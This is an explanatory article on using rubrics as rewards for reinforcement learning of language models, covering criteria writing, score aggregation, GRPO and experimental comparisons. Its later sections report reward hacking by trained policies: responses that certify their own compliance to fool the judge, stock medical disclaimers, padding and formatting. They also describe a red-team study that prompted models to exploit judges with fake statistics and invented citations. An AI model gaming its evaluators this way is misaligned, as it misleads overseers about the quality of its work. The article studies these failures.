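# Rubric-based rewards for reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks

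## How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning is a method for training language models on tasks that have no single checkable answer, such as medical advice or essay writing. For each task, an expert or a language model writes a list of criteria that a good response should meet. A judge model then decides which criteria each response meets, and the resulting score becomes the reward for training. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the word "rubric" to education, where it means explicit marking standards that different markers can apply in the same way. It is still unclear whether training on rubrics brings a model's responses closer to what people want or only makes them meet more criteria. Most experiments on this question used models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late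 2026, and relied on other models to grade them.

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a vast body of text, and then to imitate good responses to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model, usually called the policy, writes its own responses. Some procedure gives each response a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable and low-reward ones less so. The policy receives only the reward, not a correct answer to imitate, so a quality that the reward does not reflect has no effect on training.

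### Two older sources of reward

One source of reward is human preference. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a separate model, called the reward model, on many such choices until it can give any response one overall score. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents it as a way to train towards goals that people find hard to specify.

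The other source is an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the research institute Ai2, replaced the reward model with a function that gives a reward only if an answer matches the known one or a response obeys a checkable instruction. The paper called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the literature still uses that name, though "pass/fail reward" is plainer. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from rewards of this kind. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe attributes this to the reliability of hard rules, which are more difficult to exploit than learned scores, so developers can train against them for longer.

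Neither source suits a medical answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because a full correction at that speed carries risks. A program could search a response for the figure 150, but this would not distinguish a lucky guess from a response that explains why 780 is too much to give at once. An essay would have no such figure to search for.

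A reward model can score both, but it returns one number and no reasons. Gunjal and colleagues point to earlier findings that such models rely on superficial features, such as length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some annotators at OpenAI, when ranking responses to people who mentioned self-harm, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. Correcting a mistake like this is slow because it often means collecting or relabelling data. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, while a comparable judgement from a strong model costs less than a cent.

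### Writing the criteria

Here, a rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt, though some older work applies one list to every prompt. Each criterion covers a single point, and the judge decides whether the response meets it, not to what degree. Chen and colleagues call such criteria atomic.

Experts can write the criteria, as physicians did for OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench. That is expensive at the scale of a training set, so most training work uses a language model instead. Gunjal and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o a question and a reference answer, which stood in for the expert, and asked for 7 to 20 criteria, each self-contained enough for a grader with no medical knowledge to apply. They built a medical set and a science set this way, each with about 20,000 prompts. The rubrics were short, averaging 7.5 criteria. Lambert prints a simpler rubric-writing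 prompt that supplies only the user's request, with no reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same four generic criteria for every prompt, which amount to requiring that the response be correct, complete, concise and useful.

The model that writes the criteria also assigns their weights. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, it labels each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common mistake or omission) and gives it a number, from 1 to 5 for the first three labels and −1 or −2 for pitfalls. Most of these criteria are presence criteria, which reward a response for containing something. Pitfalls are meant to work as absence criteria, which require a response to be free of a fault. The signs of the generated weights are not always reliable. For example, one pitfall in the science set says the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something and has a weight of −1, so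 a judge who took it literally would subtract a point from a response that avoided the mistake. For training, the researchers reworded pitfalls as things to avoid, gave them positive weights, and set all the weights by hand: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.

With these weights, a response can miss an essential criterion and still score well. The rubric for the bicarbonate question has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, worth 5.3 points in total. A response that meets every criterion except the essential one on the safe dose gets 4.3 points, or 81 per cent, even though the instructions to the rubric-writing model define an essential criterion as one whose absence makes the response invalid.

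### Verdicts, and how they become one number

During training the judge receives the prompt, the response and a criterion, and returns a verdict of met or not met. Some papers call it a verifier. Write x for the prompt, y for the response, wⱼ for the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ(x, y) for the verdict, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The commonest way to combine the verdicts is a weighted sum, divided by the total weight so that rewards stay comparable between long rubrics and short ones:

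r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

This is additive aggregation, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation. A pass/fail reward uses the same formula with a single criterion of weight 1. A program checks that criterion by comparing the answer with the known correct answer, so the reward is either 1 or 0.

Negative weights need a different denominator. With weights of 5, 5 and −2, a faultless response would earn 10/8, which is more than full marks. HealthBench therefore divides by the positive weights alone:

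r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ max(wⱼ, 0)

Here a criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and "met" means the response has that fault. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested their own company's medical assistant in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. In one case they reproduce, a clinician describes a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user in the first sentence or two to call for help, −10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never said to call anyone, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12.

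Accounts differ on how to handle a negative score. Ravichandran and colleagues clip every score to the range from 0 to 1, so this response gets 0, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets the score of a single conversation stay below zero. The choice makes little difference to a benchmark average. It could matter more in training, because clipping gives a bad response and a much worse one the same reward when both score below zero, which removes any incentive to produce the less bad one.

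Holistic aggregation, also called implicit, skips the arithmetic. The judge gets the whole rubric at once and returns a single rating:

r(x, y) = f(x, y, d₁, …, dₖ)

where d₁ to dₖ are the criteria with their labels and f is the judge itself. In *Rubrics as Rewards* the judge answers with a whole number from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. Nobody has to tune weights. The price is that nobody can see afterwards which criterion cost the response its points.

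### What the training algorithm does with the number

Most of these studies train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, 16 in the case of Gunjal and colleagues, and the judge scores them all. With additive aggregation and 7.5 criteria per rubric, that makes about 120 verdicts for each prompt. GRPO then turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

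Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes a response with a positive advantage more probable and one with a negative advantage less probable, within limits that stop any single update from changing the policy too far. As Lambert explains, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so life-saving advice gets the same weight as the filler around it.

Under this formula, if all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) highlights this limitation for tasks that are too easy or too hard. It occurs often with pass/fail rewards, whereas a rubric with partial credit usually gives at least some responses different rewards. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Four rewards within a few hundredths of each other yield advantages as large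 as four that lie far apart, so when responses are nearly equal in quality, one mistaken verdict can determine which of them training favours. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for a related reason.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks what to do about their father's chest pain and numb arm. A made-up rubric for this prompt has five criteria with a total weight of 10, and the policy writes four responses, A to D.

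| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call emergency services now | 4 | met | – | met | – |
| Do not let him drive | 2 | met | met | – | – |
| What to tell the dispatcher | 2 | – | met | – | – |
| Risk factors | 1 | – | met | – | met |
| Later follow-up | 1 | – | met | – | met |
| **Reward** | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **GRPO advantage** | | +0.90 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

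The mean reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation about 0.166, which gives A an advantage of (0.6 − 0.45) / 0.166, or +0.90. (These figures divide the squared deviations by four. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the convention, and dividing by three would shrink all four numbers without changing their order or sign.)

Response B covers the drive, the dispatcher, the risk factors and the follow-up, but never tells the user to call an ambulance now. Training reinforces it as strongly as Response A. Response C says only to call emergency services, which is most of what the user needs, but training makes it less probable. This happens even though all twenty of the judge's verdicts are correct.

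The group still reinforces the call, but weakly. The advantages of the two responses that include it sum to +0.60, while those of the two that warn against driving sum to +1.81. The warning therefore gets about three times as much reinforcement, although the rubric gives it half the weight. This difference depends on what else the responses containing each piece of advice happened to include, and another group of four would give different numbers.

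For C to outrank B, the first criterion would need a weight above 6, more than all the others combined. It would also work to count the other criteria only once the first is met, or to add a penalty for missing the first. The haemophilia rubric adds points for the call for help and subtracts points if it is missing. A response that gets everything else right but omits the call scores (7 + 8 − 10) / 25 = 0.2, so it correctly ranks below a response that gives the call at once and nothing more, which scores 0.4.

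A holistic judge might also rate B 2 out of 10 for missing the point, depending on the judge and its instructions. *Rubrics as Rewards* instructs its judge to take an overall view, but also to give a lower score to a response that violates several criteria. That instruction could favor B, which violates one criterion while A violates three.

### Where the method came from

Using one model to grade another's output against written standards goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Anthropic wrote a list of principles, called the constitution. As Lambert describes the method, a language model first criticised and revised responses using those principles. A model then compared pairs of responses and picked the better one according to a principle, and these choices replaced human preferences in RLHF. The principles were general and applied to every prompt, and they influenced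 the policy only through a reward model trained on the comparisons.

At OpenAI in 2024, Mu and colleagues changed both things. They objected that a guideline such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the grading model too much discretion, so they broke the desired behaviour into narrow yes/no propositions, for example that a refusal contains a short apology or is judgmental towards the user. A grading model estimated the probability that each proposition was true of a response. The researchers multiplied these probabilities by weights and added the sum directly to a reward model's score during training. To set the weights, they generated responses whose ranking they already knew, from an ideal refusal down to one with forbidden content, and fitted the weights to reproduce that ranking. Average accuracy on the propositions rose from 44 per cent with the smallest grading model they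 tried to 94 per cent with the largest. The propositions covered only safety behaviour. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* acknowledges that such rules are tricky to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a high-quality essay.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 to test finished models rather than to train them, moved to a separate rubric for each prompt. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it holds 5,000 conversations about health, most of them generated by a language model from situations that physicians had listed, and 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the rubrics. These contain 48,562 unique criteria, with weights between −10 and 10, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The model under test writes the next reply in the conversation, and GPT-4.1 decides which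 criteria the reply meets. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI compared those decisions with doctors' own and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other. Two subsets recur in later work: Consensus, 3,671 conversations with criteria that several physicians had validated, and Hard, 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of the time scored below 32 per cent.

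A benchmark that scores every response between 0 and 1 needs little change to serve as a reward function, and researchers moved from benchmarks to training in about two months. In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on generated rubrics and reported that it beat versions rewarded without them. In the same month, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan and colleagues) used checklist scores to choose between pairs of responses and trained on the pairs. Huang and colleagues trained another model on rubric rewards in August. A year later, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) tabulated nineteen methods, nine of which optimise with GRPO or an extension of it.

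### Reward hacking and the second judge

Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the reward while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. It can happen without any intent, because training makes whatever earned a high score more likely. If the judge scores confident answers higher, the policy will drift towards a confident tone. Lambert treats this as a case of over-optimisation, in which the measured score keeps rising while performance on the true goal improves at first and then gets worse.

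Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. A developer can catch overfitting by testing on fresh prompts, but these do not expose reward hacking if the same judge grades them, because a trick that works on that judge will work on new prompts too. Researchers therefore distinguish the training judge, whose verdicts produce the reward, from a reference judge, a stronger model or a panel of models used only to evaluate the policy. If the training judge's scores rise and the reference judge's do not, the policy has probably learned to exploit the training judge. Some studies do not fully separate the two. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to reward their policies and to score them on HealthBench. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics differed from the generated ones used in training, and a multiple-choice science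 test gave a further check on their science policies, but any weakness of GPT-4o-mini as a judge could have inflated both the reward and the HealthBench score.

A reference judge that uses the same rubric can only correct wrong verdicts. The chest-pain example has none, so even a perfect judge would still give response B 0.6. Catching a flaw in the rubric itself takes a rubric-free judgement, in which a judge compares two responses side by side, with no list of criteria, and says which is better.

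## The view that rubrics capture intent better than pass/fail checks

The argument for rubrics is that a pass/fail check can cover only a small part of what makes a response good, as the bicarbonate question showed. A rubric states the rest of what a doctor expects, so a second doctor can read the criteria, disagree with one and change it. Nobody can do that with the parameters of a reward model. Scale AI presents this as a new role for human experts in its summary of the work by Gunjal and colleagues. The experts would design the criteria instead of labelling preferences.

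The company also writes that rubrics help a model learn why a response is good. This is an overstatement with GRPO, because the policy receives only the total score, not which criteria it met. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) argue more carefully in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that the optimiser still works with a single number, but one that can take many more values. A pass/fail reward has two levels, while five yes/no criteria can produce up to 32, provided no two combinations add up to the same total. This matters most early in training, when almost every response would fail a check that required all the criteria, as all four responses do in the chest-pain example.

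Rubrics should also close loopholes that simple rules leave open. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a one-sentence restaurant review that uses the word "delicious" at least five times. A program that counts the word would pass a response that merely repeats it dozens of times. A judge with criteria for coherence, information and genuine sentiment would mark that response down and prefer the paper's sample answer, which praises the soup, noodles, dumplings, desserts and drinks. The example is made up rather than taken from a training run. It also supports the use of simple checks, because the sample answer is two sentences long, a mistake that a program counting sentences would have caught.

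### Why many verdicts might be better than one

Judges make mistakes, and Bhattarai and colleagues give a statistical reason to prefer many narrow verdicts to one broad score. Suppose the judge's score on each criterion is off by a random error with mean zero and variance τ², and that the errors are independent of each other. If W is the total weight, the error in the reward has variance

τ² Σⱼ (wⱼ / W)² = τ² / M_eff, where M_eff = W² / Σⱼ wⱼ²

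With equal weights, M_eff is the number of criteria, so ten criteria cut the variance to a tenth. Uneven weights reduce the benefit. The chest-pain rubric has weights of 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which gives an M_eff of 100/26, or about 3.8. Raising the first weight to 7, so that the call to emergency services outweighs everything else combined, lowers M_eff to 2.9. A rubric that correctly prioritizes one vital criterion therefore depends more on the judge grading that criterion accurately.

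Shared errors do not average out, as Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance with M equally weighted criteria is τ² [ρ + (1 − ρ) / M]. For ten criteria and a correlation of 0.3, that is 0.37τ², compared with 0.1τ² if the errors were independent, and adding criteria cannot bring it below 0.3τ². Independence is doubtful even in the researchers' experiment, because their judge scores all the criteria in a single call. If it misreads the response, several scores are likely to be wrong together.

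The assumption that errors have mean zero matters more. If a judge scores confident prose 0.2 too high on every criterion, the reward will be 0.2 too high whether the rubric has five criteria or fifty. If all the responses in a group sound equally confident, GRPO removes the excess when it subtracts the group's mean. If only some do, training pushes the model towards confident prose, whereas random errors would mostly just slow training down.

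Averaging also takes much more compute than running a program. In the main medical experiment of Zhou and colleagues, rubrics had an average of 11.5 criteria, and each training step needed 5,888 calls to the judge. Grading took about 60 of the 115 seconds per step.

### Rubrics against a single score

Gunjal and colleagues presented the best-known test of this view at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on their medical and science datasets, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model using scores from 1 to 10 that the judge gave each response without seeing a rubric. The best rubric variant did up to 31 per cent better than the comparison model on HealthBench and 7 per cent better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

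Both gains are relative. In the first version of the paper, Gunjal and colleagues report a 28 per cent gain on HealthBench, from 24.9 per cent for the policy trained on the simple score to 31.9 per cent for the best rubric policy. The model started at 8.2 per cent, so training on a judge's overall impression accounted for most of the rise. The experiment also didn't test a pass/fail reward, which would be hard to construct for medical advice. It shows that a judge gives a better training signal with a rubric than without one, but not that rubrics beat pass/fail checks.

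A separate experiment helps show where the benefit comes from. The researchers trained on HealthBench's own conversations and held out 1,000 for testing.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Simple score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
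| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric adds 7.8 points to the simple score, and turning the reference into a rubric adds another 4.2. Part of a rubric's benefit is therefore expert knowledge that the judge lacked, some of which a reference answer can supply without a list of criteria. But knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because the policy still reached 31.9 per cent when Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model no larger than the policy, wrote the rubrics without a reference. Directing the judge to particular points seems to help even when the rubric adds no new information. The 1.1-point difference between the last two rows is too small to conclude that models write better rubrics than people.

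The criteria have to fit the prompt. In the first version of the paper, using the same four generic criteria for every prompt gave 24.7 per cent on HealthBench, slightly below the simple score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues that it is hard to keep every criterion in a large dataset specific, and that generic templates end up in the training set.

Other details of the rubrics mattered less than the case for rubrics implies. In a further comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, a full set of criteria gave a score of 37.2 per cent, and the essential criteria alone gave 34.9. Dropping the pitfalls left the score at 37.2, and dropping the labels that mark a criterion as essential or optional raised it to 38.8. If rubrics work because they record what experts care about, including what they care about most, removing those labels should have lowered the score. The researchers suggest that the pitfalls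 had little effect because a model cannot easily anticipate important mistakes, so the negative criteria it writes are too vague to penalise bad responses.

### Whether rubrics make up for a weak judge

If a rubric turns a hard judgement into several easy ones, small judge models should benefit most. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on 3,027 HealthBench prompts, each with an ideal response approved by clinicians. They had OpenAI's o3 write a worse version of each response, then asked judges of different sizes, from 3 billion parameters upwards, to rate both versions. Judges of every size gave the better response the higher rating more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest judges improved most.

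The researchers describe this as closer alignment with human preferences, but the test suits rubrics unusually well. They suggested that o3 remove crucial information and replace specific advice with generalities, the changes that a list of required points detects most easily. The rubrics that helped most came from a model that had seen a reference answer, which for these prompts was presumably the ideal response. Rubrics written without a reference also beat the plain rating, though by less, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on this overlap.

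A stricter test is to train policies with each judge and see how good they become. The scores below are again for HealthBench.

| Judge during training | Simple score | With a rubric | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |

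The rubric helped every judge. The smallest judge gained 4.7 points but the next smallest gained only 0.1, so the benefit does not shrink steadily as judges get larger. Scores span 2.9 points with a rubric and 3.4 without one, which is at best a slight improvement in consistency.

A rubric makes a weak judge more useful, but not as good as a strong one. Zhou and colleagues found a much larger effect of the judge even with rubrics. Their method shows the policy some of the criteria while it writes and withdraws them as training goes on. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, the policy scored 45.3 per cent on 500 HealthBench conversations. With Qwen3-32B it scored 56.4 per cent, and a 235-billion-parameter judge gave almost no further improvement. At least up to the 32-billion model, judges that agreed more with human experts on 940 criteria also produced better policies. Cohen's kappa, which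 measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.58 for the smallest judge and 0.76 for the 32-billion one.

### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared checklists with reward models. They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had four small models respond to each one. A 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then read the responses and listed the ways a response to each instruction could fail. Each possible failure became a yes/no question with a weight from 0 to 100. Training with these checklists produced a policy that met all of an instruction's constraints 75.3 per cent of the time on the benchmark FollowBench, compared with 72.8 per cent for checklists drawn directly from the instruction.

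The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to every instruction. The 72-billion-parameter model scored each response on each checklist question from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce random error. Where a program could check a requirement exactly, they averaged its result with the judge's. They kept the 40 per cent of pairs that differed most on at least one question and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the policy to prefer the higher-scoring response. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas GRPO trains on new responses that are scored as the policy changes. The policy therefore could not adapt to the judge over many rounds, so the results are weaker evidence about the effects of long training against a checklist.

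For comparison, the researchers built pairs in the same way from other scores, including scores from Skywork, a highly ranked 27-billion-parameter reward model. InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well a response meets an instruction's requirements. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare whole responses with those of another model.

| Training signal | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
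|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Comparing the second and fourth rows gives the best evidence for checklists, since both use the same judge and average the same number of scores. Training without a checklist made the policy worse on all four benchmarks, while training with one improved it on all four and on a fifth, IFEval, which tests constraints that a program can check. No other signal the researchers tried improved the policy on every benchmark.

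The title is stronger than the table supports, however. Checklists were better than the reward model at training the policy to meet stated requirements, but the benchmarks that show this are themselves close to checklists. On the two benchmarks that compare whole responses, the reward model did better, by half a point on Arena-Hard and by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, or 4.4 after AlpacaEval's correction for length. Skywork was also better at predicting which of two responses is labelled "preferred" in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. It was right 89.9 per cent of the time on the harder chat questions and 93.0 per cent on safety, compared with 80.7 and 71.4 per cent for the checklist score. Viswanathan and colleagues note that accuracy on such tests is a poor guide to how useful a signal is for training. That is fair, but these results are still evidence against checklists as a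 measure of what people prefer.

Their study also comes closest to a direct comparison with automatic checks, because they tried the programs and the judge separately. On FollowBench, the programs alone led to a score of 73.6, the judge alone to 73.8 and the two together to 75.3. For constraints on content, such as a request to consider inflation when discussing interest rates, the combination reached 66.4, while the programs alone gave 59.2 and the judge alone 55.2, both below the initial model's 60.0. In one of their examples, a model asked to translate a greeting into Spanish produced a garbled mixture of languages, which the program scored 100 and the judge with the checklist scored 0. The judge caught an error that the program missed, much as Zhou and colleagues would expect, but the scores on content suggest that judges' ratings need correcting too.

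In early experiments, the policy sometimes gamed the checklists too, by writing a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers dealt with this by adding a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly, avoid excessive or off-topic material, and suit its context. So the most successful checklists in the study included the kind of broad criterion that a checklist is supposed to replace.

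### How much of the gain remains without a rubric

Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to give the rewards and GPT-4.1 to mark the test. Gunjal and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini for both, and later studies measured its errors. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, plain rubric training, without the paper's own additions, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's HealthBench score from 23.4 to 52.0 per cent, so the gain is not just an artefact of one judge. But the test also used rubrics, and the model had trained on 4,500 other HealthBench conversations with rubrics from the same group of physicians. It could have learned what those physicians tend to reward without otherwise giving better advice.

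GPQA-Diamond uses no rubric, so it provides an independent check on Gunjal and colleagues' claim, but the evidence from it is thin. If the baseline was near the first version's 34.1 per cent, a relative gain of 7 per cent is about five of the test's 198 questions. The first version reported a gain of 13 per cent, from 34.1 to 38.6, but the higher score had a standard deviation of about four points across repeated runs. Both best results in that version came from holistic aggregation. Additive aggregation lets a developer see which criterion lost a response points, but it produced no gain outside a rubric-based test. The rubric policies trained with it scored 33.3 and 30.3 on GPQA, below the policy trained on the simple score, and the lower figure equals the initial model's.

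Bhattarai and colleagues report larger gains on the same benchmark. They generated rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and used them to train Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The judge could read the source passage, but the policy could not. The model's GPQA-Diamond score rose from 24.2 to 32.3 per cent. However, each question has four options, so the starting score is about what guessing would produce, and the model may have learned mainly to answer such questions in a usable form. The researchers did only one training run and compared it on GPQA only with the initial model, so we can't tell whether the gain came from the rubrics or from reinforcement learning in general.

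Multiple-choice tests may also be a poor way to measure whether rubrics improve open-ended advice. Zhou and colleagues reversed the sign of every criterion, so that the policy earned points for faults and lost them for merits. Its HealthBench score fell to 4.3 per cent, but it still scored 61.2 on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, against 62.3 after training on the correct rubrics. Such tests can still reveal damage from rubric training. When the researchers applied plain rubric training to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, its HealthBench score rose by 33.5 points, while its scores on MedQA and a second medical exam, MedMCQA, fell by 7.1 and 5.1 points.

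Scale AI has a commercial interest in these questions because it sells data produced by experts, and one of the main findings of its study is that expert guidance improves rubrics. This is a reason to seek outside confirmation, though the company's researchers have also published leading criticism of the method. *Rubric Dropout*, whose corresponding author works at Scale AI, measures how far the training reward drifts from a quality signal that uses neither the training judge nor its rubrics.

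The most direct test of whether rubrics capture intent is to compare open-ended responses without using a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such comparisons in medicine and science. Training made responses more complete even when the judge was strong, but the rubric-free comparisons showed that they had become less accurate, less concise, less relevant and worse overall.

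## How trained models game a rubric

Policies trained on rubrics learn habits that meet more criteria without improving the response. They usually do so without seeing the criteria, because only the judge sees the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct earned about 25 per cent of the available reward on medical prompts, but about 75 per cent when the researchers added the rubric to its instructions. The model could already do most of what the criteria required, and mainly lacked access to them. Training therefore rewards good guesses about the criteria, and the easiest guess to learn is one that earns reward on many prompts, such as telling every user to see a doctor.

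Researchers distinguish gaming from bad writing in different ways. *OPD Before RL* (2026) counts only text written to earn rubric credit without supplying the substance as reward hacking, and instructs its judge not to penalise headings, wordy organisation, weak prose or ordinary mistakes. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) also grades responses on whether every part was needed, and marks down any section or caveat included only to sound thorough. A long, accurate answer full of unrequested advice would count as honest under *OPD Before RL* but score badly under *Eat Your Precision*.

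### Responses that certify themselves

The most blatant way models game a rubric is by stating that their own response is good. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model than most rubric studies use, to follow complicated instructions. The reward was stricter than usual, with 1 given if the judge found every criterion met and 0 otherwise. Early in the project, responses began to contain lines such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving undeserved rewards.

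In one example, a teacher asks for up to five question-and-answer jokes about the numbers one to ten, with about half involving fruit or vegetables. The trained model follows every joke with a note in brackets explaining which requirements it meets. It then adds a paragraph confirming that the whole set complies, revises one joke, and prints the full set twice more before starting on a fourth copy. None of this improves the jokes, one of which only asks how high you can count on the fingers of one hand.

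The judge's instructions end by asking for a yes or no under the label "satisfied all requirements", and one claim quoted by He and colleagues is that the response "meets all requirements". The policy did not need to see the instructions to produce such similar wording.

The researchers report that the problem disappeared after they fine-tuned the judge on experts' verdicts and added a criterion against artefacts such as verbose self-evaluation. They support this with examples rather than counts, so it is unclear how common the behaviour was or how far into a training run it began. *OPD Before RL* instead uses a judge that gives no credit for a self-certifying sentence but still credits whatever the rest of the response supplies.

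### Formatting and disclaimers

Heavy formatting can make a thin answer look thorough. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily this and other tricks fool a judge using reusable rubrics, which apply to many prompts. One model read a criterion and wrote a response meant to score at least 7 out of 10 while violating the criterion's intent. It had six strategies to rotate through, including impressive formatting, irrelevant detail and fake statistics. A second model scored the response, and a third decided whether any high score was deserved.

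The third model worked from a list of nine signs of an exploiting answer. Three of them concern a response that is too elaborate for its content or its question:

- headers, tables and emoji around thin or irrelevant content
- formal frameworks or executive summaries in reply to a simple question
- "enterprise-grade" solutions to trivial problems

The other six are invented citations or authorities, far more jargon than the question calls for, exaggerated enthusiasm, made-up personal anecdotes, so much hedging that nothing can be checked, and text that reveals the instruction to cheat.

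Between 30 and 52 per cent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the method used to produce the rubric. These rates may be too high, because human checkers agreed with only 73 per cent of the third model's exploit labels, and the model was told to apply the label if it saw even one of the nine signs. The list also describes what a model writes when told to cheat, which differs from what training produces. For example, a trained policy has no instruction to reveal, and the list omits the self-certification that He and colleagues saw.

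Evidence that training itself leads to heavy formatting is weaker. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a policy can satisfy style criteria by formatting its output heavily. But with a strong training judge, medical responses went from meeting 54 per cent of style and communication criteria to only 60 per cent, the smallest rise for any kind of presence criterion. The style and communication group also includes criteria that headings do not help satisfy, such as using plain language.

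Disclaimers changed far more in the same experiment. A typical criterion requires the response to advise the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action. Responses met 26 per cent of such criteria before training and 60 per cent afterwards, the largest rise of any group. Yet judges who saw no rubric rated the trained model's responses as slightly less safe, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 5.8. Shan and Shao point out that a policy can meet these criteria by appending a stock sentence, without reasoning about what is dangerous in the particular case.

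From these figures, the extra disclaimers appear to have increased reward without making the responses safer, though advice to see a doctor is often right and a drop of 0.15 on a seven-point scale is small. The habit also occurs outside medicine. *CARE* (2026), which describes a method for revising rubrics, gives unsolicited human rights warnings as an example of a fault that a new criterion might identify.

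### Padding and keyword stuffing

Padding means adding material to meet more criteria. The material can be accurate and even relevant, which makes padding harder to identify as gaming. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a Qwen3-4B policy trained on medical rubrics with additive aggregation. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", it replied with several pages of text (10,890 characters). Physicians had written two criteria for this prompt. One requires that the referral to emergency care not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking help. The other requires the response to ask for the missing facts that would decide whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give advice for the likely scenarios. The reference judge scored the response as meeting neither.

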